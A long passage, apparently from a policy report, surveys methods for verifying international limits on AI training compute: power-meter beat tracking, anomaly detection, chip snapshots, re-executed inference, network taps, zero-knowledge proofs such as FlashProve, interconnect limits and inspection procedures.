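Suppose the beat scores 3 in every frame and moves by one step between two of them. A path that follows it gains 3 points and loses 1 for the move, which is better than staying at a frequency that now scores 0. In inference, the strongest frequency jumps around at random, so a path that follows it keeps losing points. For each frequency in each frame, the software keeps only the best path that leads there, so it doesn't have to compare all of the roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths.

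The researchers set the alarm level so that 1% of simulated lawful traces exceeded it. Each test had 200 lawful traces, so only two of them determined the level, and the true false-alarm rate could be somewhat different from 1%.

In the simulation, a site that had declared inference was using 90% of its computing power for an undeclared training run. The tracker found every run when the beat's frequency varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 cycles per second, and 96% of runs when the standard deviation was 1.5. The better of the two fixed-frequency tests found 98% of runs with a steady beat, but only 23% when the standard deviation reached 0.4.

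The meter can be fairly slow, but it needs to take at least two readings per second and average the power over no more than half a second. With one reading per second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second lowered it to 32%, because the high and low parts of the cycle cancel out. Many digital meters also filter out variations too fast for them to record properly. A meter with a sharp filter of this kind would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole frequency range, which is still a modest rate. Monthly bills and hourly readings are useless for this purpose.

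### What disguise costs at the building level

The simulated operators also tried to hide their training. In 43 of 46 tests, the tracker still found at least 95% of the five-minute traces. The most effective disguise, which the researchers tested separately, hid 73% of the traces. It did not slow the chips down, but in experiments with a model of 30 million parameters, training needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, or 81% more after the researchers tuned the settings.

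If that slowdown were the same for large models, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take about 560 days instead of 290, which would be a serious deterrent. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would need about 155 chips for a year instead of 80, which would hardly be a deterrent. Nobody has measured the slowdown at either scale.

A real training run lasts weeks or months, so the verifier can combine many weak signals. Kimpson and colleagues gave each five-minute trace a value of 1/(2√*p*), where *p* is the share of lawful traces that score at least as high. The software multiplies these values and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A trace with a *p* of 1% has a value of 5, so five such traces in a row are enough to raise the alarm. An ordinary trace usually has a value below 1 and reduces the product. This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at any point in a lawful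 run at about 0.1%, provided the traces behave like independent samples.

Against the most effective disguise, the rule caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 26 runs it missed, the evidence did not build up over time, so the rule would not have caught them however long monitoring continued.

### Other loads with a similar beat

The tracker detects a regular cycle, which loads other than training can also produce. In a separate simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate decision rules on non-training loads, including a non-AI program with a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and the oscillation of a power controller. Every rule labeled at least 97% of these traces as training.

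Some of these cases are realistic. On a real A100, an older Nvidia chip, the card's power management produced a beat of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second when the load varied. Servers that only read prompts, or that work through a large batch of documents overnight, may also have a regular beat. A verifier could list the known beats at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but would need access to the hardware.

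Lawful training is a bigger difficulty, because most proposals allow training below a limit and a small run can have the same beat as a large one. The tracker does not show which run produced the beat or how much total computation that run has used, so it is most useful at a site where the operator has declared that no training takes place.

The tracker's usefulness also depends on how much of the site's computing power the forbidden run uses. The tracker found every run that used 20%, the smallest share tested. But 80 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, are only 0.8% of a site with 10,000. The simulated sites also ran four small lawful training jobs, each with 1.25% of the computing power, and the researchers set the alarm level to ignore them. A run that MIRI's proposed limit forbids could use a smaller share than these jobs did.

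All of these results come from a model of a data center. The training part uses published measurements, but the researchers had to build the inference part and have not compared it with real traces. Experiments on single chips cannot supply the missing evidence, because a chip working alone has no other chips to exchange data with. On one A100, the beat changed the power draw by only about 0.4%. The researchers plan to measure real training on many chips with an external meter, but do not yet have the hardware.

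There is some evidence that outside instruments can trace an oscillation to one site. Mughees and colleagues describe an investigation by the utility Dominion Energy, which attributed a persistent oscillation of about 14.7 cycles per second in Northern Virginia to a single data center campus, though this doesn't show that training caused it.

Equipment that protects the grid could make the regular power swings from training harder to detect. Racks, backup power systems and batteries can all smooth the load before it reaches the building's meter, and grid operators want them to. The verifier could put the meter between the battery and the chips, where the load still varies. If the battery is inside the server rack, the meter has to go there too, which is much less convenient than metering the whole building.

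### Checking for departures from declared work

The methods described so far try to recognize training. Scher and Thiergart described an alternative in which the verifier records the operator's declared work and later looks for anything that differs from it. The verifier then needs no examples of training to build the detector and doesn't have to predict every way an operator might disguise training. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, so the operator has to declare everything the chip will do.

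Kimpson tested this on one H200 running a model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating tokens. He used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the recordings at random values and treats a recording as unusual if only a few splits separate it from the others. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive five-second recordings look too unusual.

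The program flagged at least 99.9% of the recordings of training, including training under five kinds of disguise. In a full day of testing, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. In 47 of the episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the program rarely flagged the inference between episodes.

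The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. Only 28.5 minutes were inference, all of it token generation. There were no false alarms during inference, but over so short a time the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. If an inspector had to investigate each one, that would be far too many even at a single site.

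A classifier that had learned from training examples on the same chip did almost as well. It also caught all 188 episodes, but it detected only 76% of one disguised run and raised three false alarms during the 28.5 minutes. The classifier needs examples of training, preferably including disguised runs, while the other approach needs good recordings of lawful work, which are harder to get than one might expect.

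Recordings from one session were not enough. A reference made from about four minutes of token generation on one day flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. The main experiment avoided this by using recordings from several days. A commercial data center would also have to record many more kinds of work, across many models and customers. Kimpson did not test how well the method works with that variety. The method seems more practical for a site that runs a few models than for a general cloud provider.

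A verifier would notice some mistakes in the reference recordings but not others. The verifier uses some recordings to define normal work and others to set the alarm level. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the idle time, which anyone would have noticed. When idling was missing only from the first set, the alarm level rose to accommodate idling. The program then missed all 188 episodes, but it also raised no alarms on declared work, so the verifier would have thought everything was fine.

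A dishonest operator could also corrupt the recordings used to set the alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, detection of the best-hidden run fell from 100% to zero. The program still flagged ordinary training, so testing it on a known run of ordinary training would not have exposed the corruption.

Inspectors therefore have to control what the chips do during the recordings. Kimpson compares this to checking nuclear warheads against a recorded template, where the hard part is proving that the template came from a real warhead. Inspectors should also test the monitor with training that closely resembles the declared work. An alarm justifies an investigation, as an anomaly does under nuclear safeguards, but even with a good reference it doesn't prove a violation, because the operator may have made an honest mistake or changed its plans.

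### How much computation a meter can miss

A compute limit restricts the amount of training, so the verifier also has to know how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) concludes that power alone is a weak guide to this amount. On an A100, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the length of the numbers and also on their values. The same energy reading can therefore come from very different amounts of computation.

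The researchers assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really took place. They then ask how much more the chip could have done without drawing more power than the declared work might plausibly need. The hidden work has to fit within the uncertainty about energy, and also within the time that the declared work leaves free. As a fraction of the chip's full capacity, it can be no larger than the smaller of

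*h* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*q* + *b* and (1 − *h*) × *g*.

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and *q* is the lowest energy per hidden operation. *b* covers uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't computing, and *g* is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. The worst case for the verifier is a chip that spends 42% of its capacity on declared work. With the A100 figures, the first expression is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51 + 0.26 and the second is 0.58 × 2, and both come to 1.16. The result can exceed 1 because operations on shorter numbers are faster.

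A verifier learns no more from a bound of 1.16 than from counting the chips. The bound may be too pessimistic, since it combines several worst cases that might not occur together. But the problem also appeared in test runs of matched honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy. The dishonest ones performed hidden work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

More information lowers the bound, but the conditions soon become demanding. If the verifier can repeat the declared work on its own chips and also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, the bound falls to 0.34. Without the clock speed it stays near 1, and there is no usable way to check the clock speed yet. The bound falls to 0.071 if the hidden work has to resemble one of two language-model workloads that the researchers measured. Ruling out the power draw of a cold, unused chip reduces it to 0.059.

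These figures come from one chip model, and the energy readings came from the chip's own counter. Kimpson and colleagues have no equivalent bound for a whole building, where an operator could spread the work across many chips. If the same fractions did apply to 10,000 H100s, which could perform at most 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, the demonstrated 41% would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to exceed a limit of 10²⁵. The most favorable bound, 5.9%, would be about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would be good enough for a limit of 10²⁵ if no other site contributed to the run, but it is more than four times MIRI's limit.

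## Checking an operator's account of what its chips computed

A power meter can show that a site's activity needs explaining, but an operator could still hide too much computation from it. The operator knows what its chips did, so a verifier could demand a detailed account and test random parts of it. Shavit's 2023 design does this for training, although its hardest part remains unsolved. Most later prototypes deal with inference, which is easier to repeat.

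### Snapshots, records and repeated training

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory during training, so each chip holds some of the parameters and updates them at every step. Shavit would use those parameters as evidence:

1. At random times, software built into the chip briefly stops the work and copies the parameters to the operator's storage. The chip also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that in practice no other data would produce. It stores the hash where the operator can't change it, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts.
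2. The operator keeps a record of each training run. This contains the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and regular saved copies of the whole model, known as checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of these files, which reveal nothing useful about the contents but would expose a later change.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random from the registry, checks them for tampering and reads their stored hashes.
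4. For each hash, the operator has to identify the training run that the parameters came from.
5. A cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, repeats parts of that run. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
6. The same cluster works out whether the run broke the rule and reports only the answer.

An operator who had carried out a forbidden run could not provide an honest record without revealing the violation, and a false record would have to match the results when the training was repeated. Shavit would treat a refusal to provide a record as a sign of guilt, as auditors do with missing accounts.

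Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the trusted cluster repeats only parts of it. For Llama 3.1 405B, repeating 1% of the training would take 1,000 H100s about 11 days at 40% utilization. A treaty body could afford that, but the same cluster could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so under MIRI's limit somebody would have to monitor the verifier's cluster as well.

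### How many chips to inspect

The chips in a registry check are either present or missing. In Shavit's scheme, the inspector has to find a chip that took part in the forbidden run and also saved a snapshot of it. If *q* is the share of the operator's chips in the run, *w* the chance that such a chip has saved a snapshot, and *d* the detection rate the verifier wants, the number of checks is

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *q* × *w*).

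Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and that inspectors come every 30 days. The chance that a chip saves at least one snapshot between inspections is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At peak speed, this takes about 4,000 chips, or 4%. For a 90% detection rate, the formula gives 59 checks, and Shavit's table gives 60 a year, or five a month.

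Real chips don't reach their peak speed, so the run would occupy more of them and be easier to find. But a snapshot from before the run passed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the run might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises the 90% only for runs that reach twice the limit. A verifier that wanted to catch smaller violations could set its trigger at half the legal limit, which would roughly double the number of checks.

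The number of checks also depends on how many companies supply the chips. If several companies contribute to one run, each uses only a small share of its own chips, and an audit of a single company could easily miss the run. Shavit proposes sampling from the world's chips as if they had one owner. With 10 million chips, this would take about 6,000 checks a year for the same run. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the formula gives about 7,600 checks a year for just the operator with 100,000 chips.

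### What is missing from Shavit's scheme

Some of the hardware exists. Shavit's proposal requires chips that run only software with a valid signature and can prove to an outsider which version they are running. He noted in 2023 that some AI chips might already have many of the necessary features. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had also agreed to adopt Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks its software. Caliptra is open, so a rival government can look for hidden weaknesses in it.

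The proposed snapshot software must detect when a chip is training a neural network, but the same chips are also used for climate simulations, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the chip to distinguish the two. He would exempt some chips until this problem is solved, so the scheme would give no assurance about those chips. The classifiers based on a chip's power draw might reduce the number of exemptions.

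The repeated training is the most serious problem. The idea comes from proof of learning, a method that lets a developer show it trained a particular model. Other researchers have fooled early versions. Shavit needs something stronger, because his opponent knows the true record and might use more computation to fake one than to do the training run itself. He suggests that operators create each model's starting parameters by a known random procedure and submit a hash of the training data before training begins. Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret. But he offers no method that is both efficient and provably hard to fool, and calls finding one a task for future research.

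### Repeating declared inference

Inference is easier to check because each request can be checked separately. The operator declares the model, the prompt, the settings and the reply, and a trusted machine runs the same request again. As with missing chips, if 1% of the declared replies are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

This would help verify a training limit because an operator that used its chips for training would have to account for the time. It could claim that the chips were answering users. But to produce replies that match the declared model, it would have to run that model, which would take some of the time it was trying to explain. The verifier would still need to know how much time the declared replies should have taken, which is uncertain for the same reason that utilization is.

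Repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, even when the operator's account is honest. Chips round the results of their sums, and when thousands of sums run in parallel, the order of addition can vary, which changes the last digits. Occasionally this changes a word in the model's reply. The test therefore has to allow some differences so that honest operators aren't wrongly accused, but not so many that a dishonest operator can blame rounding for a false account.

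One solution is to compare the model's internal calculations as well as its words. *TOPLOC* describes software that saves small fingerprints of these calculations as the model generates text. Another provider can use the fingerprints to check whether somebody changed the model or the prompt. Checking takes a fraction of the time the original run took, partly because the checker already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together instead of generating them one at a time.

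Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, proposes a way for two states that distrust each other to check computations by repeating them. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the chips, and the operator commits to the record before it knows which parts the verifier will examine. The verifier picks random samples, and an isolated facility repeats them. Each side brings its own trusted computer, and the two compare results. Neither government has to trust a machine the other built, as it would with Shavit's shared cluster.

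The design also compares the declared work with what the chips could have done, and clears their memory so that nothing undeclared stays there. These additions matter for a training limit because repeating the declared requests does not reveal any requests or training runs that the operator left out.

### Recording the network

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash everything that entered or left. An auditor could later ask for the data behind a hash and have a secure facility analyze it, so the operator could not withhold an inconvenient message or replace it with another.

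Inference need not produce too much data to handle, because text is compact. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate that 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would send and receive at most about 1.4 megabytes per second. For 10,000 chips, that comes to about 17 terabytes a day, which fits on one large hard drive.

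Recording the traffic between chips is much harder because the links are optical and extremely fast, and a tap has to divert some of the light. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, including whether the remaining light would need amplifying and whether factories could make enough secure taps in time. It recommends starting with a demonstration at an inference site. Tapping only the connections into and out of a cluster avoids these difficulties but would not record training traffic that stayed inside it.

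Ulyssean built physical taps in 2025, and Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, did so in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines taps with repeated inference on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm was still building the pilot, and was working separately on hashing network data, clearing memory and analyzing power use. Taps and repeated inference are therefore no longer purely theoretical, but a rack is tiny compared with a commercial data center, and the rack's owner is trying to make the pilot succeed.

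### FlashProve and cryptographic proof

To check a computation by repeating it, someone has to see the model and the prompt, even if only inside a secure facility. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it is a file that shows a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers used.

Random tests reduce the checker's work. Suppose someone claims that a matrix C is the product of two others, A and B. A checker can choose a random list of numbers *r* and compare A(B*r*) with C*r* instead of repeating the multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the test takes about 1,700 times less arithmetic than the full multiplication. Proofs for AI models use more elaborate tests of this kind, with extra steps to hide the parameters. These tests require exact equality, so ordinary rounding also causes problems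 for them.

Until recently such proofs were far too slow for large models. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting on AI verification, they took many orders of magnitude longer than the inference itself, but researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare.

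The provider of a model first publishes a commitment to its parameters, which works like a fingerprint. For each reply, the provider can then produce a proof that the reply came from the model with that fingerprint. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the parameters. Researchers tested this on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token.

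Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 running FlashProve handled about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checked it in about 17 seconds. The commitment took 39 minutes to prepare and could be used for about 16 million requests. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

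Making the proofs still took 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, so proving 1% of such work would add 70% to 95% to the GPU time. But a verifier may need proofs for much less than 1%. If a service handled a million requests and the verifier randomly chose 300 of them afterwards, the proofs would add 2% to 3%, and one H100 could produce them in about 47 minutes. With random sampling, the amount of computation is probably no longer the main obstacle.

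Compatibility may be a bigger problem. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial services normally use decimal numbers and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a comparison with 192 replies from ordinary inference, none of which matched the whole-number version at every token. A provider would therefore have to change how it runs its models or accept a looser test that proves less, though the mismatches do not show that the replies were false.

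The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, far fewer than many real conversations contain, and works only with models that activate just part of their network for each token. It hides the model's parameters but not its design, and the time taken to make a proof might leak information about the parameters. Anthropic has proved mathematical properties of the protocol with Lean, a program for checking proofs, but those guarantees do not automatically cover the fast checking software. The company describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact.

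Other groups are working on the same problem. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that produces proofs for an auditor but does not hide everything. If the current version were used on a secret model, the proofs would reveal the parameters after about 20,000 uses, so it suits models whose parameters are already public. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, removes the limit on the number of proofs per commitment but needs 32 to 64 bytes of storage per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters, that is 13 to 26 terabytes, which a large provider could easily store.

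### What a valid proof leaves open

A FlashProve proof covers one reply. It does not show which chip generated the reply, when, or what the other chips at the site were doing. An operator with 10,000 H100s that needs only 2,000 of them to answer its users could provide a valid proof for every reply while the other 8,000 trained a new model. In 90 days at 40% utilization, those 8,000 chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

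Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab have discussed proving how much computation a training run used. Such a proof could replace the trust a regulator now places in a developer's calculation, but it would not rule out a second run on other chips. To rule that out, the verifier needs a complete list of the chips and an account of how each one was used over time.

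FlashProve comes much closer to what a regulator would need to enforce a rule about which models a company may offer to the public. The regulator could send its own prompts and demand proof that an approved model had answered them. Verifying a training limit requires ruling out undeclared work, which is harder for any method based on declarations.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Limiting the connection speed between groups of chips avoids this difficulty because it slows large-scale training, whatever the operator declares. Copies of a model on different groups have to exchange parameter changes at every training step, but they can answer users separately. Slow links should therefore hinder training far more than inference.

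Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1 to illustrate how much more data must be transferred in training than in inference. The changes to its 671 billion parameters take up 1.34 terabytes at each training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, each copy of the model must transfer roughly 10¹¹ bytes per second, about 100,000 times as much as 72 chips need for inference.

MIRI's draft agreement uses a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second to decide which chips belong to one cluster, but does not limit connection speed in this way. Sending 1.34 terabytes at that speed takes about seven minutes, so ordinary training of a model that large would be very slow. Smaller models would be less affected.

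The limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested is about 3,000 times stricter, at one megabyte per second between servers. Sending the same 1.34 terabytes would then take more than 15 days. Their project, which Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised, used two servers with two A100 chips each:

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2 to 3 gigabytes per second |
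| Training with a method that communicates rarely | Bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

The ordinary training averaged 16 to 24 gigabits per second, but the data moved in short bursts close to the full speed of the 100-gigabit link. A 25-gigabit link would have stretched out those bursts and probably slowed the training, but it could still have carried the average traffic of these small models. The stricter limit separated training from inference in every test. The distributed training method that communicates rarely reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes but still set off the alarm. Image generation came close to the limit at only one request every two seconds, so a busy image service might need a higher limit. Loading a model onto the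 chips briefly exceeded the limit, which the verifier would have to allow for.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a small team could install the monitoring software in a couple of weeks. It measures only the amount of traffic, so it reveals little about the model or its users. The software could also be useful soon as a voluntary measure, before any treaty exists.

The tests show much less about whether the limit would work against a determined state. The researchers used four chips with slow internal links, which poorly represent a commercial cluster, and did not test weather simulation or the many experiments that AI companies run. An operator could falsify readings from software it controls, use unmonitored connections, or adopt future training methods that need even less communication. A limit built into hardware would be harder to tamper with, and Amodo has made a prototype of one. Even a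 perfect limit on communication between groups of chips would not stop training within a single group, so a large group could exceed a low compute threshold without using the restricted links. The verifier therefore has to choose the group size based on the threshold.

### Reinforcement learning

All these methods are harder to apply to reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, because it combines training and inference. The model generates many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely, and the changed model generates new ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and only the adjustment looks like ordinary training.

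Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt, and 77% if it trains on only one in ten. Its share of the chips' time is probably higher, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train.

Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and the developer keeps one attempt in ten. A verifier who counted only the adjustments to the model would record 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would exclude the computation that other models use to write training text, but here the model in training writes its own. A treaty would have to say explicitly whether the computation used for that writing counts.

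Even a clear definition would be hard to enforce by observation. The chips that write the attempts can work separately, so a limit on connection speed might not hinder them much, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test this. A power meter would record the irregular pattern of inference. The adjustments could run on a smaller cluster, which might be the only part that looked like training. Shavit's scheme would also be hard to apply, because an operator cannot commit in advance to training data that the model has not yet written.

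Checks on the model's identity seem more promising. During reinforcement learning, the model that writes the attempts keeps changing. If chips reserved for inference are allowed to run only registered models, a changed version will eventually fail comparison with the registered one, provided the changes are larger than the rounding differences the test tolerates. Lawful developers would then have to register every new version. With FlashProve, the commitment alone takes 39 minutes, which is practical for a model that changes once a month but not for one that changes every few minutes.

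## Deciding whether the limit has been broken

A power trace may look like training, a chip may be missing from its rack, or an employee may report something odd. Each can have an innocent explanation. The verifier has to investigate these signs, weigh them together, and reach a judgment that other governments will accept, preferably before the suspected training run is finished.

### Six layers and their shared weaknesses

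Baker and colleagues group the available checks into six layers, each a set of similar checks that could, in principle, do the verifier's whole job. That job is to confirm that operators did the work they declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist.

A violator has to get past only one of the four, so the system is about as strong as its weakest part. If the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared cluster, a careful violator will build the undeclared cluster and face a 30% risk of being caught.

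| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own signed records | A design flaw or a hidden backdoor |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encryption without a shared key, or links that have no tap |
| Analog sensors | Power and similar readings, plus repeated samples of declared work | Faked records, or work small enough to fit in the margin of error |
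| Whistleblower programs | Employees who choose to talk | A small and loyal team |
| Staff interviews | Employees who give something away | A small team that lies well |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Good counterintelligence |

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent, but some of them share weaknesses. Taps and sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyze their data, so someone who compromised those computers could defeat both. All three technical layers monitor AI chips, so they would all miss a model trained on thousands of consumer devices. The three layers that rely on people are all less likely to expose a project with few participants. Meta listed 529 contributors to its Llama 3 models and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, but a secret project could need far fewer if AI took over much of the engineering.

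A shared weakness can greatly reduce the value of an extra layer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the three personnel layers has a 60% chance of exposing a secret project. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Now suppose one project in five has a team so small and loyal that no layer can expose it, and each layer independently has a 75% chance of exposing any other project. Each layer still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 79%. A verifier should therefore prefer layers that fail for different reasons.

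Technical and personnel layers complement each other well because defeating a chip's security features takes specialists, and each specialist involved is another potential witness. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, which is a small enough group for a verifier to contact.

The layers suit high limits better than low ones. Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, which is 15 times MIRI's limit. Baker and colleagues doubt that sensors or personnel checks would be reliable for small-scale uses of a model, because the work could fall within the margin of error and would need few people. Both reasons also apply to a small training run.

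### How many false alarms to expect

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows. A test that judges each window separately will raise about 2.9 false alarms a day at a single lawful site. At 500 lawful sites, it will raise 1,440 a day, or more than 500,000 a year. For comparison, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

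The verifier can get far fewer false alarms by combining windows. If it raises an alarm only after three suspicious windows in a row, and the windows are independent, a lawful site will set off an alarm on about 0.03% of days. However, the verifier will miss some weaker signals. Even at a higher rate of 0.1% per site per day, 500 lawful sites would produce about 180 false alarms a year, which a well-staffed inspectorate could investigate.

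This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but some recur because a job resembles training. Suppose a data center summarizes a large batch of documents every night, and the job's power draw rises and falls as regularly as a training run's. If the test misclassifies the job as training in one window, as Kimpson and colleagues' decision rules usually did with similar loads, it will probably do so again in the next window and the following night. Collecting more data then only strengthens the wrong result. If five of the 500 sites run such a job, they will set off the test every day and add 1,825 false alarms a year, ten times as many as chance produces at all 500.

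If the verifier ignored each site's known regular jobs, the daily alarms would end, but the operator would know when to schedule a forbidden run. Exempting a job is safer if the verifier repeats random parts of it to confirm that it took place.

Violations are probably rare, so any single alarm is weak evidence. If one site breaks the limit in a year when lawful sites produce 180 false alarms, an alarm has less than a 1% chance of being the real one. A follow-up check that wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms would leave about two lawful sites under suspicion alongside the guilty one. This works only if the follow-up errs for different reasons than the original test. The nightly document job would also cause a false alarm on a second power meter, but probably not on a device that measures traffic between servers, because the job needs little of that traffic.

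### From an alarm to a finding

Suppose an alarm comes from a site with 10,000 H100s whose operator has declared only inference. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe responses. Together with the tests already available, they suggest a procedure like this:

1. The verifier asks for an explanation. The operator says that the chips were summarizing documents and produces the records. Arms control treaties have often used a standing commission of experts from both sides to discuss such questions early.
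2. The verifier runs a control test. It asks the operator to repeat the job at an agreed time and then stop it. The suspicious pattern should appear and disappear with the job. Meanwhile, trusted chips repeat random samples of the original work.
3. Inspectors visit. They compare the chips with the registry, look for undeclared network links, and interview staff separately. They can also take larger samples than in a routine inspection. If doubts remain, the two sides may allow people to read the operator's code.
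4. The verifier estimates how much computation remains unexplained and judges whether the operator broke the limit.

A successful control test shows only that the document job could have caused the alarm. To show that it did, the operator needs good records from before the alarm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organizations keep auditable records of important activities and give selected records to inspectors on request. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent by giving inspectors access to a facility's records.

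The time available to investigate depends on the limit. At a site this size, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes most of a year, so a month-long investigation could still finish in time to stop it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about three days, and the operator could easily take that long to answer the verifier's first letter. A low limit would therefore require the verifier to stop the chips before investigating. Baker and colleagues include such a pause as an option, but only for extreme cases. At $2 per chip-hour, a pause would cost this operator $480,000 a day, and few governments would accept that after every false alarm.

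A guilty operator would also benefit from delay, so a treaty should make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. Similarly, under nuclear safeguards, others can presume that a state that blocks inspectors has something to hide. The treaty also has to specify who is responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest holding a cloud provider or host government responsible if it failed to report a violation, because it should normally notice one before a foreign verifier does.

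The final judgment will probably be uncertain. For example, investigators might be unable to explain work equal to 60% of the limit, or their estimate might range from half the limit to twice the limit. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a state could not get away with a series of violations that were each too unclear to punish. This makes sense as deterrence, but it would also punish some innocent operators.

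To decide whether a compute limit has been broken, an inspector has to establish only how many operations the chips performed, not whether the model will cause harm. Harm would be harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, for example, they told missile types apart by their neutron emissions. AI has no comparable test for whether a model will cause harm.

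### Who starts an inspection and who judges the result

Several treaties allow challenge inspections, which begin when one state accuses another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, say that states tend not to request these inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally. They propose that an anomaly in computing data should trigger an inspection automatically.

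An automatic trigger also keeps an inspection from being an insult. If 180 false alarms a year lead to 180 visits, most visits will be to lawful sites, so a visit is little evidence that a country is dishonest. Governments would still argue, but about the trigger level, and an operator who knew the level could try to stay just below it. Some random visits would make that riskier.

In the treaties Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, the parties' own inspectors do the checking in 95% of bilateral cases, while multilateral treaties use an international body's inspectors about 47% of the time. They recommend a new international organization for AI, partly because a suspected violator would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Recruitment may be difficult because, by their estimate, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior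 engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million.

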